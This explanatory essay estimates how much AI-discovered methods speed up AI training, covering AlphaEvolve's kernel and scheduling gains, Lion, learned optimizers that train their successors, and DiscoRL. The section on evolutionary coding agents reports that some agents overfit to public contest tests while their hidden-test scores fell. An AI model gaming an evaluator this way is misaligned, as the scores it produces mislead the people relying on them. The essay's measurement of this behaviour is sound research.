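AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each needed a game built for one kind of problem. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to edit ordinary code and can work on any problem where a program can score the answers. Google has used it to make training about 1% faster for Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. The published figures can be used to estimate roughly how much more the same kind of improvement could give.

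### Edit, score, select

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. A person writes an evaluator, a program that runs a candidate solution and returns one or more scores.
2. The person also supplies a seed program, which has to run but can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change.
3. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier programs and their scores from a database and puts them into a prompt. A Gemini model then proposes an edit, usually as a piece of old code and its replacement.
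4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. Promising programs go into the database, and the loop returns to step 3.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. The original system used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce fewer but better ones. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, since building only on the current best program could leave the system with small variations on one idea. To save compute, the evaluator can start with easy tests and run the more demanding ones only on programs that pass. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption software, only correct programs with top scores return to the database.

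In an experiment on matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve got worse results when it always started from the seed program instead of building on earlier edits, and when it used only a small language model. A better Gemini therefore makes a better AlphaEvolve. Whether this creates a self-improvement loop also depends on how much AlphaEvolve can improve Gemini.

People still do a lot of work before the loop can run. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

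### A 1% cut in training time

Chips multiply large matrices in small blocks, or tiles, because whole matrices don't fit into fast memory. To multiply two $n \times n$ matrices using square tiles of side $t$, a simple kernel loads about $2n^3/t$ numbers, so doubling $t$ halves the amount of data loaded, as long as the tiles still fit. The best tile size also depends on the shapes of the matrices and on what else the kernel does, so engineers either write a rule for choosing tiles or run a new search for every shape.

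AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing tile sizes in one of the kernels used to train Gemini. It scored each rule by the kernel's running time on Google's TPU chips. The team collected matrix shapes from real use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and kept the other half to test the result. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, compared with several months for the same work by engineers. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the engineers' time at weeks. Tile size doesn't affect the mathematical result, so the gain is in throughput.

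The total saving is much smaller than 23% because the kernel takes up only part of the training time. By Amdahl's law, if the kernel's share of the time is $f$ and it becomes $s$ times as fast, then

$$\text{saving} = f\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

If "23% faster" means 1.23 times as fast, the kernel now needs 81% of its old time. A total saving of 1% then implies that

$$f = \frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} \approx 0.053$$

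So the kernel took about 5.3% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save. In the hypothetical 29-day run, AlphaEvolve's rule would save seven hours, and a kernel that took no time would save a day and a half. Successive 23% speedups of the kernel would save 1%, 0.8% and 0.7% of the original training time.

If 23% instead means that the kernel takes 23% less time, it is 1.30 times as fast. Its original share of training time was then $0.01/0.23$, or 4.3%, and the limit also falls to 4.3%.

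Rounding affects this estimate more than the choice between these readings. A saving reported as 1% could be from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the kernel's share could be between about 3% and 8% on the first reading. The 23% is also an average over many matrix shapes. If the shapes that take up most of the training time sped up by only 5%, the kernel's share would be about 21%, and further speedups to the kernel could save more training time.

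Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, but Google's compiler probably produces the code for much of that work, which would explain why this kernel's share is only 5%. Engineers write custom kernels like this one where they need more control. AlphaEvolve could tune other kernels too, and the combined saving could then exceed 5%, up to the limit set by full utilization of the hardware.

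### Attention, data centres and chips

AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32% and the steps before and after it by 15%. Novikov and colleagues' example was a model that Google runs on GPUs for inference, so the change didn't shorten training. If attention took 20% of inference time, a 1.32-fold speedup would save about 5%. The saving could still help a self-improvement loop by making AI systems that do research cheaper to run. During the search, the evaluator compared each version's output with the original's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs.

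Another result concerns Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for ranking the machines that have room for a job:

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{c}{m} + \frac{m}{c}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. If a job would use half of each on one machine, the score is −3. If it would use half the free processor capacity but only a tenth of the free memory on another, the score is −5.8. Borg therefore ranks the first machine higher, because the job would use equal shares of its free processor capacity and memory.

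The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Nobody has published how much of that is useful for training AI. If all of it were, this gain and the faster kernel would together allow about 1.7% more training on the same machines, or a fortieth of a doubling.

AlphaEvolve's contribution to chip design was modest. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. But Novikov and colleagues note that design software used later in the process found the same improvement independently. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the launch, quotes chief scientist Jeff Dean calling an AlphaEvolve circuit design "counterintuitive yet efficient". If he means the same circuit, Novikov and colleagues describe it much more modestly.

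The 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers came from a different kind of search. AlphaEvolve started with a program that looks for multiplication methods by gradually adjusting numbers, much as training adjusts a neural network, and rewrote it. Each version's score depended on how few multiplications its methods needed. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve changed the optimizer, the starting values and the loss, among other things. Some changes were standard, such as replacing Adam with AdamW. The improved program found a method with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method applied twice.

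That saves 2% of the multiplications each time a program applies the method, and lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792. But neural networks normally use real numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. On real matrices, the 48 complex multiplications could therefore require as many as 144 real ones. Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, give a version that avoids this problem by using only rational coefficients. The extra additions and rounding errors that limit Strassen's method on AI chips could still cancel a 2% saving. Novikov and colleagues do not report using the method in training.

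The AlphaEvolve paper describes the gains to AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models as "moderate" and says that feedback takes months to reach its next version. The 2026 update lists many new uses but gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, and Google Cloud repeats the original 1% reduction in its marketing to businesses. Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small store of fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months.

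The update reports larger gains for some outside companies. Klarna, a financial company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improved the model's quality. Google DeepMind doesn't explain which changes produced these gains, so we can't tell how much came from higher throughput and how much from better learning. A twofold gain is probably easier to find in a program that few specialists have tuned than in Gemini's training code.

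### Scoring accuracy instead of speed

The kernel search could not have improved how Gemini learns, because its evaluator scored only running time and AlphaEvolve could change only the tiling. With a different evaluator, AlphaEvolve can search for better ways to learn. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used it to design probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes as it processes a prompt. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

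Kramár and colleagues wanted to train the probes on short prompts and use them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The seed design took a weighted average over all the tokens, which can dilute a harmful request in a long text, and it missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. AlphaEvolve scored designs on a combination of their false alarm and missed attack rates, and its best design missed 5% of the long attacks. The weighted average error across all the tests fell from 3.53% to 2.53%.

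The best human design had an error of 2.50%, and the difference between it and AlphaEvolve's design is not statistically significant. AlphaEvolve's design is also a variation on MultiMax, a family of probes that Kramár and colleagues introduced. MultiMax probes use the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all of them.

The seed design caught up when Kramár and colleagues trained it directly on long prompts. Its error fell to 2.38%, but training took 22 times as much compute. By the third test, AlphaEvolve's design is therefore a compute-efficiency gain, saving at most a factor of about 22 in training compute on this task. Kramár and colleagues also note that training every candidate on long prompts would have greatly increased the compute needed to run AlphaEvolve.

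Probes are tiny, so this does not show that AlphaEvolve can improve how Gemini itself learns. Testing on small models can also mislead the search. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026), AlphaEvolve searched for activation functions that help small networks generalize on artificial data. It started from ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and first rediscovered known functions such as GELU. The functions that best balanced a high score with usefulness on other tasks recombined standard parts. Later in the search, AlphaEvolve produced very elaborate functions that depend on the whole batch of training examples.

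### What coding agents change

A high final score doesn't show whether an agent found a new idea or tuned an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined the individual edits in 121 runs of four open-source systems that work like AlphaEvolve. The tasks came from mathematics and programming contests, and each run had 100 rounds. A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and its labels mostly agreed with those of human reviewers on a sample of 200.

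The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score. Changes that made a program more efficient had 1.61 times the odds of raising it. About 30% of the lines that the agents added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same line of descent.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numerical settings, using 24 evaluations per program. The tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 of 15 cases. The later rounds of these runs therefore often achieved no more than ordinary tuning could have. METR similarly found that most of the agents' accepted changes in the nanoGPT speedrun were tuning.

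Some of the apparent progress was overfitting to the evaluator. Programming contests have public and hidden tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the contest problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose but its hidden-test score fell by 1,610 rating points, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same hidden tests.

These results may not fully carry over to AlphaEvolve, which can use thousands of model outputs and evaluations that need much more computation. Its developers also tested the tiling and scheduling rules on data not used in the search.

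### What it would cost to score a learning method

An evaluator can check and time a kernel in seconds, and if the test inputs are realistic, a kernel that is faster in the test should also be faster in the full training run. To score a learning method, however, the evaluator has to train a model with it.

Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours on each candidate. If a compute-hour means an hour on one AI chip, and a chip costs $3 an hour, 1,000 candidates would cost:

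| What the evaluator runs | Chip-hours per candidate | Cost of 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One minute of kernel timing | 0.017 | $50 |
| A small training run | 100 | $300,000 |
| A thousandth of the hypothetical 29-day run | 7,000 | $21 million |
| The whole 29-day run | 7 million | $21 billion |

Testing 1,000 candidates would use as much compute as one complete training run, even if each test were a thousandth of full size. Full-size tests would also take too long. The search for the 48-multiplication method needed 15 successive mutations, and 15 consecutive 29-day runs would take more than 14 months, however many chips the company had.

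Training results also vary by chance. Suppose that a method gives a gain $g$ and that the standard deviation between identical runs is $\sigma$. For the gain to be twice its standard error, an experimenter needs about

$$n = 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{g}\right)^2$$

runs of each version. That is 8 runs each if the noise is as large as the gain, but 200 each if it is five times as large. Kernel timings vary too, but repeating them costs almost nothing.

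Small runs are cheaper but can miss methods that only help at scale. A staged evaluator would make this problem worse if it rejected such methods in the first round. Meanwhile, the price of an experiment near the size of the leading models appears to have risen faster than researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024, according to Whitfill and Wu's data.

Cheap evaluators therefore make throughput gains easier to find than improvements in learning, although they could help find both. The optimizer Muon came out of the nanoGPT speedrun when a run cost about $10. An AI could find a similar method if its evaluator scored candidates by their loss after a fixed amount of training, but testing whether the method still works at scale would require paying for larger runs.

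## Lion and learned optimizers

Two years before AlphaEvolve, Google researchers ran an automated search that scored candidate optimizers by how well they trained a model instead of how fast they ran. The search found Lion, which at first seemed to cut the compute for training some image models as much as fivefold. Other researchers have replaced an optimizer's formula with a small neural network. This network also needs training, so they could test whether a learned optimizer can train a better version of itself.

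### Gradient descent and Adam

For each batch of training examples, the program computes a gradient for every parameter, which is how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, moves each parameter a little way downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$$

Here $w$ is the parameter, $g$ its gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. With a gradient of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.003.

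Under this rule, a parameter whose gradient is a thousand times larger also moves a thousand times as far, so one learning rate seldom suits every parameter. Adam, published in 2014, keeps two running averages for each parameter, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for its square:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

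The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays at 0.3, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both settle at 0.3 and each step has size $\eta$. The step size is also $\eta$ if the gradient stays at 0.0003. If the gradient keeps flipping between 0.3 and −0.3, $m$ stays near zero and the steps shrink to about a twentieth of $\eta$. AdamW, the usual version for language models, also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which is known as weight decay.

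### A search through short programs

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote AdamW as a short program and let an evolutionary search rewrite it using 45 mathematical functions. In each round, the search picked two programs at random from a population of 1,000, copied the better one, and added, deleted or altered one statement. The new program then replaced the oldest one in the population.

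The search scored a program by using it to train a small model, which took up to 20 minutes on one TPU v2 chip. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but ran only about a tenth of them, because most of the rest duplicated earlier ones. The whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days.

The best of two million random programs was far worse than AdamW, so random guessing would not have worked. Tuning AdamW's numerical constants would not have been enough either, since a search limited to those constants did worse than the full search even with four times the compute. Lion therefore came from a change to the formula itself, unlike many of the improvements coding agents have made since.

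Many programs did well on the small tests but badly on larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore retested the promising ones on tasks 10 times larger and then 100 times larger, keeping only those that beat the baseline each time. The models they eventually wanted to train could be over 10,000 times larger than the first tests.

The researchers simplified the winning program, so the published rule is partly their work. The original program took the arcsine of each gradient, for example, and divided $m$ by $\sqrt{m^2}$, a roundabout way to get the sign of $m$. The researchers removed the arcsine after finding that it made no difference to quality, and merged two averaging steps into one.

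### One Lion update by hand

Lion keeps a single running average and uses only the sign of a mixture of that average and the latest gradient:

$$c = 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c) + \lambda w\big), \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the weight decay. Take a parameter of 0.5 with a running average of 0.02, a new gradient of −0.3, $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Then

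$$
\begin{aligned}
c &= 0.018 - 0.03 = -0.012, \quad \text{so } \text{sign}(c) = -1\\
w &= 0.5 - 0.0001 \times (-1 + 0.05) = 0.500095\\
m &= 0.0198 - 0.003 = 0.0168
\end{aligned}
$$

Earlier gradients were positive on average, but the new one is negative enough to make $c$ negative, so the parameter rises. The running average remains positive, so the parameter would have fallen if Lion had used the sign of this average instead of the sign of $c$. Simplified versions that used the average's sign performed worse than AdamW.

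A gradient of −300 would have produced the same step. Lion also takes full steps when the gradient keeps changing sign, where Adam would barely move, so it needs a smaller learning rate. In several of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the rate was a tenth of AdamW's. Lion uses less memory because it stores one average instead of two. One image model that needed 16 chips with AdamW fitted on 8 with Lion, and training steps generally ran 2–15% faster.

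### The original results

Chen and colleagues reported large gains on images and smaller ones on text:

| Task | Lion compared with AdamW (Adafactor in the last row) |
|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet pictures, medium-sized vision transformer | 77.4% accuracy against 75.5% |
| The same, with heavily altered training images | 80.8% against 80.1% |
| Pretraining on 300 million images | Same accuracy with 3 to 5 times less compute |
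| Generating 256×256 images | Same quality in 2.3 times fewer steps |
| Language models of up to 731 million parameters | Up to twice as fast |
| Language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters | No difference in perplexity |

The three- to fivefold saving comes from comparing networks of different sizes, where a vision transformer trained with Lion matched one about twice as large trained with AdamW. Lion also did better on the smaller network alone. An earlier team had trained that network with AdamW for four million steps, and it still performed worse than the Lion version did after one million.

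The last row is the most relevant to leading language models. Models of that size trained with Lion did score slightly higher on language tests than those trained with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam (the largest averaged 61.7 against 61.3 on language understanding). But Chen and colleagues consider perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. They suggest that the choice of optimizer matters less when the training data are plentiful and of high quality.

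### Comparisons with a well-tuned AdamW

By 2025, researchers had proposed many other optimizers, often claiming that these were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change improved the loss by more than 0.003. They measured each alternative's speedup by estimating how much training data AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

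Much of the claimed progress came from weak baselines. Many earlier studies copied a recipe from GPT-3 with a peak learning rate of 0.0006, but Wen and colleagues found that 0.008 worked best for AdamW on a small model. Tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer compared with an untuned AdamW could therefore appear to double training speed without being any better.

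Comparing two optimizers with the same settings is unfair, because the best settings can differ. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with 0.1. Comparisons partway through training can also mislead, because the loss curves can cross several times before the end.

After proper tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank as models grew. The best alternatives, including Muon, the hand-designed optimizer from the nanoGPT speedrun, were 1.3–1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the speedup no longer improved scores on other tests, where AdamW averaged 67.15 and Muon 66.98. A fitted curve predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, although nobody trained a model of that size for the study.

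This is the opposite of what happened with the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. With the same number of tokens per parameter, the 1.2-billion-parameter model takes about 85 times as much compute to train as the smallest one, so testing these optimizers on small models would exaggerate how much compute they save in a large run.

In these tests, Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but it fell further behind as models grew. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain Lion's better results in 2023, because Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of both optimizers. They found the largest savings on images, which Wen and colleagues didn't test, and had already found no difference in perplexity when they trained large language models.

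Optimizer rankings also depend on batch size, the number of examples used in each step. On ImageNet, Lion worked best with batches of 4,096 images and AdamW with 256. Chen and colleagues expect Lion to have no advantage with batches smaller than 64. Wen and colleagues attribute their disagreements with another 2025 benchmark largely to that benchmark's smaller batches.

### Lion in current practice

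Google adopted Lion commercially for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a survey, cites this application. It also notes that Lion's abrupt switch between −1 and +1 can keep some models from converging, and describes a variant, RLion, that replaces the switch with a smooth curve.

Wen and colleagues write that AdamW was until recently the standard optimizer for language models. They name Kimi K2, which used a version of Muon, as a notable exception. The main 2026 studies of learned optimizers compare their results with AdamW and Muon rather than Lion. None of these works reports a leading language model trained with Lion.

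Lion's idea of basing updates on signs has lasted better than the optimizer itself. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) used a separate evolutionary search that also produced sign-based updates, though it kept some of Adam's scaling. That search used training runs of only 500 steps, so its update rule may not work well in long runs.

### Replacing the formula with a network

A learned optimizer has no fixed formula. A small neural network receives the gradient and other information, such as running averages, and outputs the change to each parameter:

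$$w \leftarrow w - U(g, m, v, \ldots;\, \theta)$$

The network $U$ has its own parameters, $\theta$, which are learned in an outer process called meta-training. Meta-training uses $U$ to train many small models and adjusts $\theta$ so that those models reach a lower loss. A common method shifts $\theta$ slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, trains models with both versions, and moves $\theta$ towards the better one. Averaging these comparisons over many random directions gives an approximate gradient for $\theta$.

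The largest attempt at a learned optimizer was VeLO, which Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) meta-trained with about 4,000 TPU-months of compute. For each matrix of parameters in the model being trained, an LSTM produces the settings for a tiny network, which then computes the update for every number in the matrix. VeLO also receives the planned number of training steps, so it can lower its step size towards the end.

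On each of 83 fairly small tasks, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. It also did better on over 85% of the tasks than a hand-designed optimizer for which the researchers had tried 1,000 different settings.

Those tasks resembled the ones used in meta-training. Beyond about 500 million parameters, VeLO fell behind standard optimizers. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, its training became unstable, and an untuned Adafactor did better with a quarter of the batch size. VeLO also performed poorly on runs of more than 200,000 steps. In one chemistry task, it took 46,000 steps to beat the result a standard optimizer reached in 184,000, but in runs of 200,000 steps or more its results got worse in absolute terms.

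*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) independently compared VeLO with five standard optimizers at their default settings on four larger tasks, with less favourable results. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one task and was not faster overall. It also needed tuning, because its results depended on the number of training steps the user specified in advance. On one task it reached the target in time only with the lower step count, and on another only with the higher one.

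### Meta-training in a few hours

*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reduced the compute needed for meta-training to 4.5 GPU-hours. Its network is meta-trained on four datasets of 8-by-8-pixel images. To help the network generalize, Celo2 lets the user choose the learning rate and rescales each update to a standard size, so the network has to learn only the updates' relative sizes and directions. Celo2 remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than those used in meta-training, and outperformed AdamW and VeLO on it.

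But much of this is borrowed from human work. Celo2 passes the network's output through the same equalizing step as Muon and uses AdamW for some of the parameters. In one comparison on a 124-million-parameter model, Muon and a version of Celo2 differed only in the input to that step, which was a running average of the gradient for Muon and the network's output for Celo2. The final losses were 3.3564 for Muon and 3.3559 for Celo2. The difference is a sixth of the 0.003 that Wen and colleagues required before accepting a change to a setting.

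Learned optimizers also tend to fail in the later steps of long training runs. Each practice run usually starts from a new, untrained model, so the optimizer is trained repeatedly on the early steps and rarely on the later ones. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, save the state of a practice run at its lowest loss and often resume from there. At first this made meta-training unstable. They fixed this by training the learned optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one and gradually switching to a score based on the loss alone.

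The ELO method takes less than 7 GPU-hours. Applied to Celo2, it beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion parameters.

| Learned optimizer | Meta-training | Largest language model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 4,000 TPU-months | 8 billion parameters | Unstable, worse than Adafactor |
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion | Better than AdamW |
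| Celo2 with ELO | Under 7 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion | Better than AdamW, worse than Muon |

A small gain in training speed can justify meta-training an optimizer if the meta-training takes little compute. An optimizer that makes training 1.1 times as fast saves 9% of each run. At that rate, VeLO would have had to be used on runs that would otherwise take 44,000 TPU-months in total to save as much compute as its meta-training used, while Celo2 would need only 50 GPU-hours of such runs. But in Moudgil and colleagues' tests, Celo2 takes 1.3 times as long per step as Adam, mostly because of the equalizing step, so it must cut the number of training steps by 23% to match Adam's training time. Wen and colleagues cite work that brings the overhead of such equalizing steps below 10%. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam because it stores more running averages.

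### Small gains in compute efficiency

Lion and the learned optimizers change how a model learns, so they pass the equal-FLOP test whenever they reach a lower loss than AdamW. AdamW can usually catch up with a little more training, which makes them compute-efficiency gains. (Lion's smaller memory needs and faster steps work more like throughput gains.)

VeLO's most impressive result came on one of its 83 tasks, where almost every other optimizer failed. A standard optimizer also succeeded after enough tuning, so even this result did not go beyond what existing optimizers could achieve. VeLO saved its users a search for good settings, which is much more valuable to a researcher who trains many different small models than to a company preparing one very large run.

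For language models, a 1.1x gain is about a seventh of a doubling, and a 1.4x gain is about half. Dozens of attempts since 2014 have produced only modest gains over a well-tuned AdamW on language models, and the best of these gains seem to shrink with scale. Someone may still find a much better optimizer.

### Optimizers that train their successors

Lion could only serve as a better starting program for the search that found it. It cannot speed up that search, because every candidate has to train the test model with its own update rule. A learned optimizer can do more, because another learned optimizer could train its parameters.

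Whether this would compound depends on how much extra meta-training improves the optimizer. Suppose a learned optimizer is 10% faster than Adam, and each 1% of additional meta-training makes an optimizer 0.1% faster. If the learned optimizer replaces Adam in meta-training, this is like adding 10% more compute, so its successor is about 1% faster than it is. The generation after that gains another 0.1%, and the total improvement over Adam levels off at about 11.2%. For the total to keep growing, 1% more meta-training would have to make the optimizer at least 1% faster.

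The evidence suggests a much weaker effect. VeLO's meta-training took about 650,000 times as many chip-hours as Celo2's, yet Celo2 works better on large models. The two differ in design and were meta-trained on different chips, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect, but design mattered far more than the amount of meta-training.

Researchers at Google tried several times to train learned optimizers using other learned optimizers or themselves. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, used a finished learned optimizer to train a new one from scratch, though they had trained the first generation with Adam-style methods. They compared this to a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, becoming complete enough to compile itself.

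In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trained learned optimizers without any hand-designed ones. They started with ten random networks that trained one another. About every three hours, the program compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that was training it. At first the networks learned slowly or not at all. After several days they matched Adam set to one learning rate for all tasks, and as they improved, they trained one another faster. By the end of the ten-day run, on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores, they outperformed Adam even when Adam's learning rate was tuned separately for each task.

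This was a real feedback loop, but it started from optimizers that barely worked, where rapid improvement is easiest. The final comparison also used the same kinds of task the networks had trained on. Ten days of results are not enough to tell whether the optimizers would have kept improving far beyond Adam's performance.

Metz and colleagues tested whether VeLO could train other learned optimizers. In small experiments, it often did so as well as Adam, though training sometimes diverged, meaning that the loss rose out of control. They then used VeLO to repeat its own meta-training on about 4,000 machines. The new optimizer soon matched tuned Adam on more than half of the test tasks, but then training diverged, though VeLO could keep improving a simpler optimizer design from 2020. The researchers concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach", because training an optimizer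 differed too much from the tasks VeLO had learned on.

Newer work on learned optimizers has mostly returned to using hand-designed optimizers for meta-training. The experiments in *GradMetaNet* (2025) use Adam, and ELO uses AdamW. ELO's networks also begin by imitating AdamW or Muon, depending on their design. Another attempt at self-training might go better with Celo2, which is more stable on unfamiliar tasks, but Huang and colleagues do not report trying one.

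## AI-found learning rules, architectures and model edits

With a learned optimizer, a person still writes the loss that produces the gradients. DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, learned this part too, for agents that play games. Other AI systems have searched for new architectures, rewritten the code of AI agents and edited a model's parameters directly. Utilization doesn't limit changes like these.

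### A rule learned from many agents

In reinforcement learning, an update rule turns an agent's experience into changes to its network. People wrote the standard rules, including GRPO. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, replace the written rule with a neural network called the meta-network. It reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, then sets targets for how likely each action should be and what the agent should predict. In simplified form, there are two nested updates:

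$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\, D(\text{targets}_\eta, \text{outputs}_\theta), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta\,\nabla_\eta\, R(\theta')$$

The first update moves the agent's parameters $\theta$ to bring its outputs closer to the targets, where $D$ measures the distance between them. The second update adjusts the meta-network's parameters $\eta$ to increase $R$, the reward that the updated agent earns. Suppose an agent moves left half the time in some situation, and the meta-network sets a target of 70%. The first update might raise the share to 55%. If moving left more often increases the reward, the second update makes the meta-network set higher targets in similar situations.

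The meta-network starts out random, so its first targets are useless. DeepMind trained many agents that shared one meta-network, each in its own environment, and used their combined results to improve its targets. The agents also made extra predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. Some of these came to indicate upcoming large rewards and how random the agent's future actions would be.

An earlier DeepMind paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), described a rule learned only on toy problems that worked to some extent on Atari games. DiscoRL used much harder environments. Its first rule, Disco57, was learned on 57 Atari games, and Disco103 added the ProcGen and DMLab-30 collections.

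According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), Disco103 matches or surpasses human-designed rules on Atari, ProcGen and the survival game Crafter. Of these, only Crafter tests transfer, since the other two were part of its training. DeepMind also tested both rules on the unseen games NetHack and Sokoban, and reports that they performed well in environments that look and work very differently from those used for discovery. The rule also worked for agents that were larger and trained on more data than those in the original population.

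Discovery took a lot of compute. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that Disco103 required 2,048 TPU v3 cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best version, while DeepMind's standard test trains one agent on one game for 200 million steps. If both figures count steps in the same way, the discovery used as much play as about 170 ordinary runs. A rule that halved the experience an agent needs would save that much play after about 340 runs.

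### Independent tests of Disco103

Gaspard trained small agents with Disco103 on six tasks, for 4 million steps each, and compared it with the older, human-designed DQN. Disco103 did better on two Atari games, Qbert (874 points against 409) and Seaquest (441 against 389), and worse on the other four tasks. In Breakout it averaged 1.6 points against DQN's 9.2, although Breakout was one of the games used to discover the rule. Gaspard's agents read the console's memory instead of the screen and trained far less than DeepMind's, so the results don't contradict the original ones, but they suggest that the rule's advantage depends on the kind of agent and the length of training.

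Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested the Disco103 rule on simpler games. Disco103 keeps a memory from one update to the next, which let agents learn the game Catch whether its rewards were a thousandth or a thousand times their normal size. When Luo kept erasing the memory, agents could no longer learn from the smaller rewards. After Luo reversed the controls in Catch, Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, leading by 0.516 on the recovery measure. But when both methods could store the same amount of past experience, DQN led by 0.090.

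Disco103 probably doesn't make its successor easier to find, because it trains game-playing agents, while a human-designed procedure trains the meta-network. It could help a self-improvement loop if it also improved the reinforcement learning used for reasoning models, but the tests on DeepMind's project page all use games and simulated worlds.

DeepMind found that using more environments, and more varied ones, leads to better learning rules. People had designed all 103 environments it used, and Gaspard tried to replace them with games whose rules came from random neural networks. The resulting learning rule beat its untrained version on all 26 test games, but DQN beat it on all six human-designed tasks. Gaspard's agents had only 225 million steps of experience, so it isn't clear how good such a learning rule could become.

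### A search for new architectures

ASI-Arch, from a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions, searches for new forms of linear attention. Like an LSTM, linear attention keeps a running summary of the text, so computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. The baseline was DeltaNet, a human-designed architecture.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a language model receives summaries of earlier experiments and relevant ideas from about 100 research papers, then proposes an architecture and writes the code. Other programs reject duplicates and obvious mistakes. The system trains a small model with the new design, has a language model fix the code if it crashes, and writes a report on the results for later rounds.

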